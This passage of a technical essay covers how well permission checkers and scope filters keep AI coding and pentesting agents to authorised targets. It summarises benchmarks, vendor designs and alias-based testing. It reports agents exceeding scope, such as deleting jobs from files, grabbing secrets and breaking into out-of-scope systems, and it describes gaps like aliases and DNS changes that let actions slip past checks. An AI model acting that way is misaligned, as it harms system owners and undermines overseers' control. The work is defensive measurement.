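The judge comes late because it is slow and needs the results of the earlier steps. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. While the agents did routine operations work, such as cancelling old computing jobs, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets.

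In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. After the researchers added a sentence stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch, the products' miss rates on those actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

A separate comparison used nine models as judges and varied what they could see:

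| Information given to the judge | Misses without a stated scope | Misses with a stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| the request and the agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
| the same, plus what the tools returned | 62% | 2% |
| the same, plus each target's current owner and status | 59% | 1% |

Knowing more about the target helped only when the judge also knew the rule. For job cancellations, stating the scope helped little unless the judge also saw the tools' output. Judges missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they saw only a command with a job number, which they couldn't match to an owner, and 4% when they also saw whose job it was.

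These conditions were favourable, because Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key and included no attackers. Even so, Codex's checker approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because their impact seemed small. Ordinary code should therefore refuse any action that the checker finds "not authorised".

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a test of hacking agents, also found that judges need to see the scope. Five professional penetration testers labelled 4,897 tool calls as in or out of scope. When judges saw only a general safety policy, seven of the eight caught almost no violations. When they also saw the user's request, which stated the scope, they caught between 60% and 94%. The testers themselves disagreed on 11.9% of the calls, so some boundaries were unclear even to experts.

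### A working version

IntentFlow, the system Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) present in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, covers much of this procedure. It checks the recipients, file paths and web addresses in an agent's tool calls against what the user authorised. A hand-written directory resolves phrases such as "my manager", and a register maps 46 aliases to 11 web addresses and follows redirects.

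In 50 test attacks, the agent picked a genuine but wrong value from a trusted source, such as the legal team's email address when the user had asked for the manager's. A defence that checked only where each value came from let all 50 through. Another defence, which required the value to appear word for word in the user's request, stopped all 50 but also refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because the users had referred to a person or an address by an alias. IntentFlow stopped all 50 attacks and completed all 50 legitimate tasks.

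It did worse on a separate set of requests involving web addresses, completing only 14 of 30 legitimate ones. When it let unresolved addresses through, it still completed 14 and now allowed 5 of 30 attacks. When it asked a person about the unresolved cases instead, it completed 28 and allowed no attacks, assuming the person always answered correctly.

Ameur and colleagues gave IntentFlow a correct list of what each user had authorised, so these results don't show how well it would interpret a real request. IntentFlow implements only part of step 7. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved call and refuses to run the call if the fingerprint has changed. This catches a change to a hostname in the call, but not a change in where that hostname leads. Guarding against that requires pinning.

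### Two vendors' designs

Two companies that sell penetration-testing agents describe similar layers. Their own accounts, given below, don't include leak rates or overblock rates.

Escape's *AI Pentesting Scope* describes three places where it enforces scope. A proxy blocks out-of-scope requests from the agent's browser and code, the agent's software checks the same rules when choosing where to go, and the prompt states the scope. In Strict mode, the agent tests only the URLs that the customer lists. The recommended Standard mode can add related systems, such as an API that a listed site calls.

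Customers can also ban URL patterns and particular operations. In GraphQL, a query language, many operations can share one URL, so the proxy reads the operation's name from the request body. It can then block "deleteAccount" without blocking the other operations at that URL.

These bans still depend on names. One default rule stops DELETE requests to any URL containing "user", which could also stop an agent from deleting an outdated user guide. Strict mode lets pages load files from any host whose name contains "cloudfront.net", a domain that many unrelated customers of Amazon's content delivery network share. The exception covers only read requests, but matching the end of the hostname would be safer than matching any part of it.

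*How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design* (Shah) describes a filter that intercepts both web traffic and DNS lookups and permits only listed domains. In one test, the application's behaviour led an agent towards production infrastructure, and the filter blocked the request. Aikido treats production as out of scope unless the customer explicitly adds it, and warns before a test if a target looks like production.

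The blocked request is good evidence that the filter stopped something the agent's judgement had not, but it doesn't show how often the filter misses a target. If a permitted staging hostname used the production database, as in the Replit case, a domain filter would allow the request and record no blocked attempt.

Aikido also has what it calls a soft boundary, for systems that agents must use but must not attack, such as a login portal. The agents can reach these systems, and only an instruction keeps them from attacking.

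### Testing with alias sets

To find missed aliases, a tester can collect many names for one target and require the same verdict for all of them. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's answers to related inputs compare. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) calls the expected connection between inputs and outputs a metamorphic relation. If V(n,a,t) is the verdict on using name n for action a at time t, the relation here is:

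if d(n₁,t) = d(n₂,t), then V(n₁,a,t) = V(n₂,a,t).

Any pair of names that breaks the relation exposes a fault, even if the tester hasn't decided which verdict is right. If the system refuses billing.example.com and allows pay.example.com, at least one answer is wrong. But a system that allowed all the names would satisfy the relation, so the tester also has to record the correct verdict for each target. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same method to agents by rewording problems in ways that shouldn't change the answer.

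For the running example, the test set should include spelling variants, a CNAME alias, an alias with its own address record, an IPv6 address, the old redirect and the phrases that staff use. For a file, it should include relative paths, symbolic links and hard links. The tester should try each name through every tool the agent has. In some tests, the tester's DNS server should also change an address between the check and the connection.

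The tests should run against a harmless copy of the invoicing system that logs every request it receives, so that the tester can check whether the agent reached the target without relying on the agent's own report. The tester should also record which layer stopped each attempt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents and found that no prohibited request succeeded while a gate was in place, but the gate had to refuse requests in 5 of 90 steps. Counting only successful requests would have made it look as if the agents had made no prohibited requests.

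A second set should contain look-alikes that the system ought to allow. Examples are docs.example.com, which shares invoicing's address, a manual page called "How to issue an invoice", and a test copy of invoicing that the agent may use. The tester then reports two rates:

- leak rate = leaks ÷ tests with a prohibited target
- overblock rate = overblocks ÷ tests with a permitted target

A single accuracy figure can hide a complete failure to block prohibited targets. If 980 of 1,000 tests involve permitted targets, a system that allows everything is 98% accurate but fails all 20 tests involving prohibited targets, a leak rate of 100%.

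Pairing the two sets makes it harder to score well by always allowing or always refusing. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but a change in one field makes it authorised in one scenario and unauthorised in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both right. Without information about who had authorised what, ten leading models passed 5.8% of the pairs and carried out both requests in 55%. An alias test could pair pay.example.com with help.example.com in the same way.

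### Benchmarks for staying in scope

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure whether agents keep to their permitted targets. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, the set of 128 operations tasks that Yang and colleagues later reused. A prompt may identify the permitted job by its exact name, its ticket number or a range of tickets, and the environment also contains similarly named jobs belonging to other people. Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones.

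More than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode's judge didn't examine. For example, an agent that couldn't find the command for cancelling a job might delete the job from the file that listed it. An alias test that covered only shell commands would have missed such edits.

UnderSpecBench, from *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to an alias set. It has 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, and the environment and correct action are the same in every version of a task. The target's description ranges from a full, unique name to something like "the old one". Of the runs in which agents acted, 55.8% to 67.8% affected the wrong target or went further than necessary, and vague descriptions were the main cause of wrong targets. But "the old one" could refer to several objects, whereas an alias refers to one, so an agent that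 handles vague descriptions well by asking for clarification may still fail to recognise an alias.

The wording of a test can also give away the answer. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope, but did so in 17.1% of matched runs when the researchers removed that passage. Similarly, if a prompt lists every alias of the invoicing service, the agent only has to check names against the list, so the test doesn't show whether it can recognise an unfamiliar one.

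*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 hacking tasks that an agent can complete only by leaving the stated scope. Eight models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. By contrast, the agents in Yang and colleagues' study proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs with a stated scope. The most likely reason for the difference is that the tasks in the second study had a permitted solution.

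ScopeBench also shows why a tester should look at what agents attempt. Agents submitted the secret text, proving a violation, in only 227 of the 558 runs that the study counted as violations. A model that read the logs found the other 331, though it sometimes flagged runs with no violation. In 46 of the 331, the agent obtained the text but did not submit it.

| Benchmark | What changes between tests | Several names for one forbidden target? |
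|---|---|---|
| AmPermBench | how precisely the prompt describes the permitted targets | no, but it includes look-alikes |
| Overeager-Bench | whether the prompt states the scope | no |
| UnderSpecBench | how clearly the prompt describes the action and target | partly, through vague descriptions |
| ScopeBench | whether there is a scope, and its wording | no, although the grader resolves aliases |
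| SudoBench | who gave an instruction and what they may authorise | no, it varies authority instead |

None of the five measures how often a ban on one of a target's names also blocks its other names. IntentFlow's tests include aliases, but mainly to check that legitimate requests still work. An operator who wants to know how often aliases get past a ban will therefore have to build the test set.

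### How many tests are enough

A test with no leaks doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a leak, the leak rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an agent that met a forbidden target 500 times would leak about five times. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a leak.

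The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 300 tests consist of 30 aliases tried ten times each, and the filter always gives the same answer for the same name. Then there are really only 30 tests, and the true rate could be almost 10%. This limit applies only to aliases like those in the set, so it wouldn't cover IPv6 addresses if nobody thought to include them.

The same formula shows how many runs it takes to see a rare failure. For the six break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 runs, p ≈ 1/23,500. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester would need

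n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 70,400 runs.

This calculation treats every run as equally risky, but four of the six break-ins came from the one exercise with the shared company name. The pooled rate is an average over all exercises:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where wᵢ is exercise i's share of the runs and pᵢ is its failure rate. If, for illustration, 100 of the runs used the exercise with the shared name, its own rate was 4%, about 940 times the pooled one. Adding safe runs lowers the average without making the faulty exercise any safer. Anthropic already knew of seven runs with break-ins when it widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Dividing by that larger total gives a pooled rate of only about one in 69 million.

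The failure rate can be high when an exercise is faulty. In a later experiment, Anthropic researchers built a simulated hacking task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. At a 30% rate, nine runs give a 96% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

A tester who suspects a particular fault, such as a shared name or an alias with its own address record, should build a test case for it, run it repeatedly, and report its leak rate separately.
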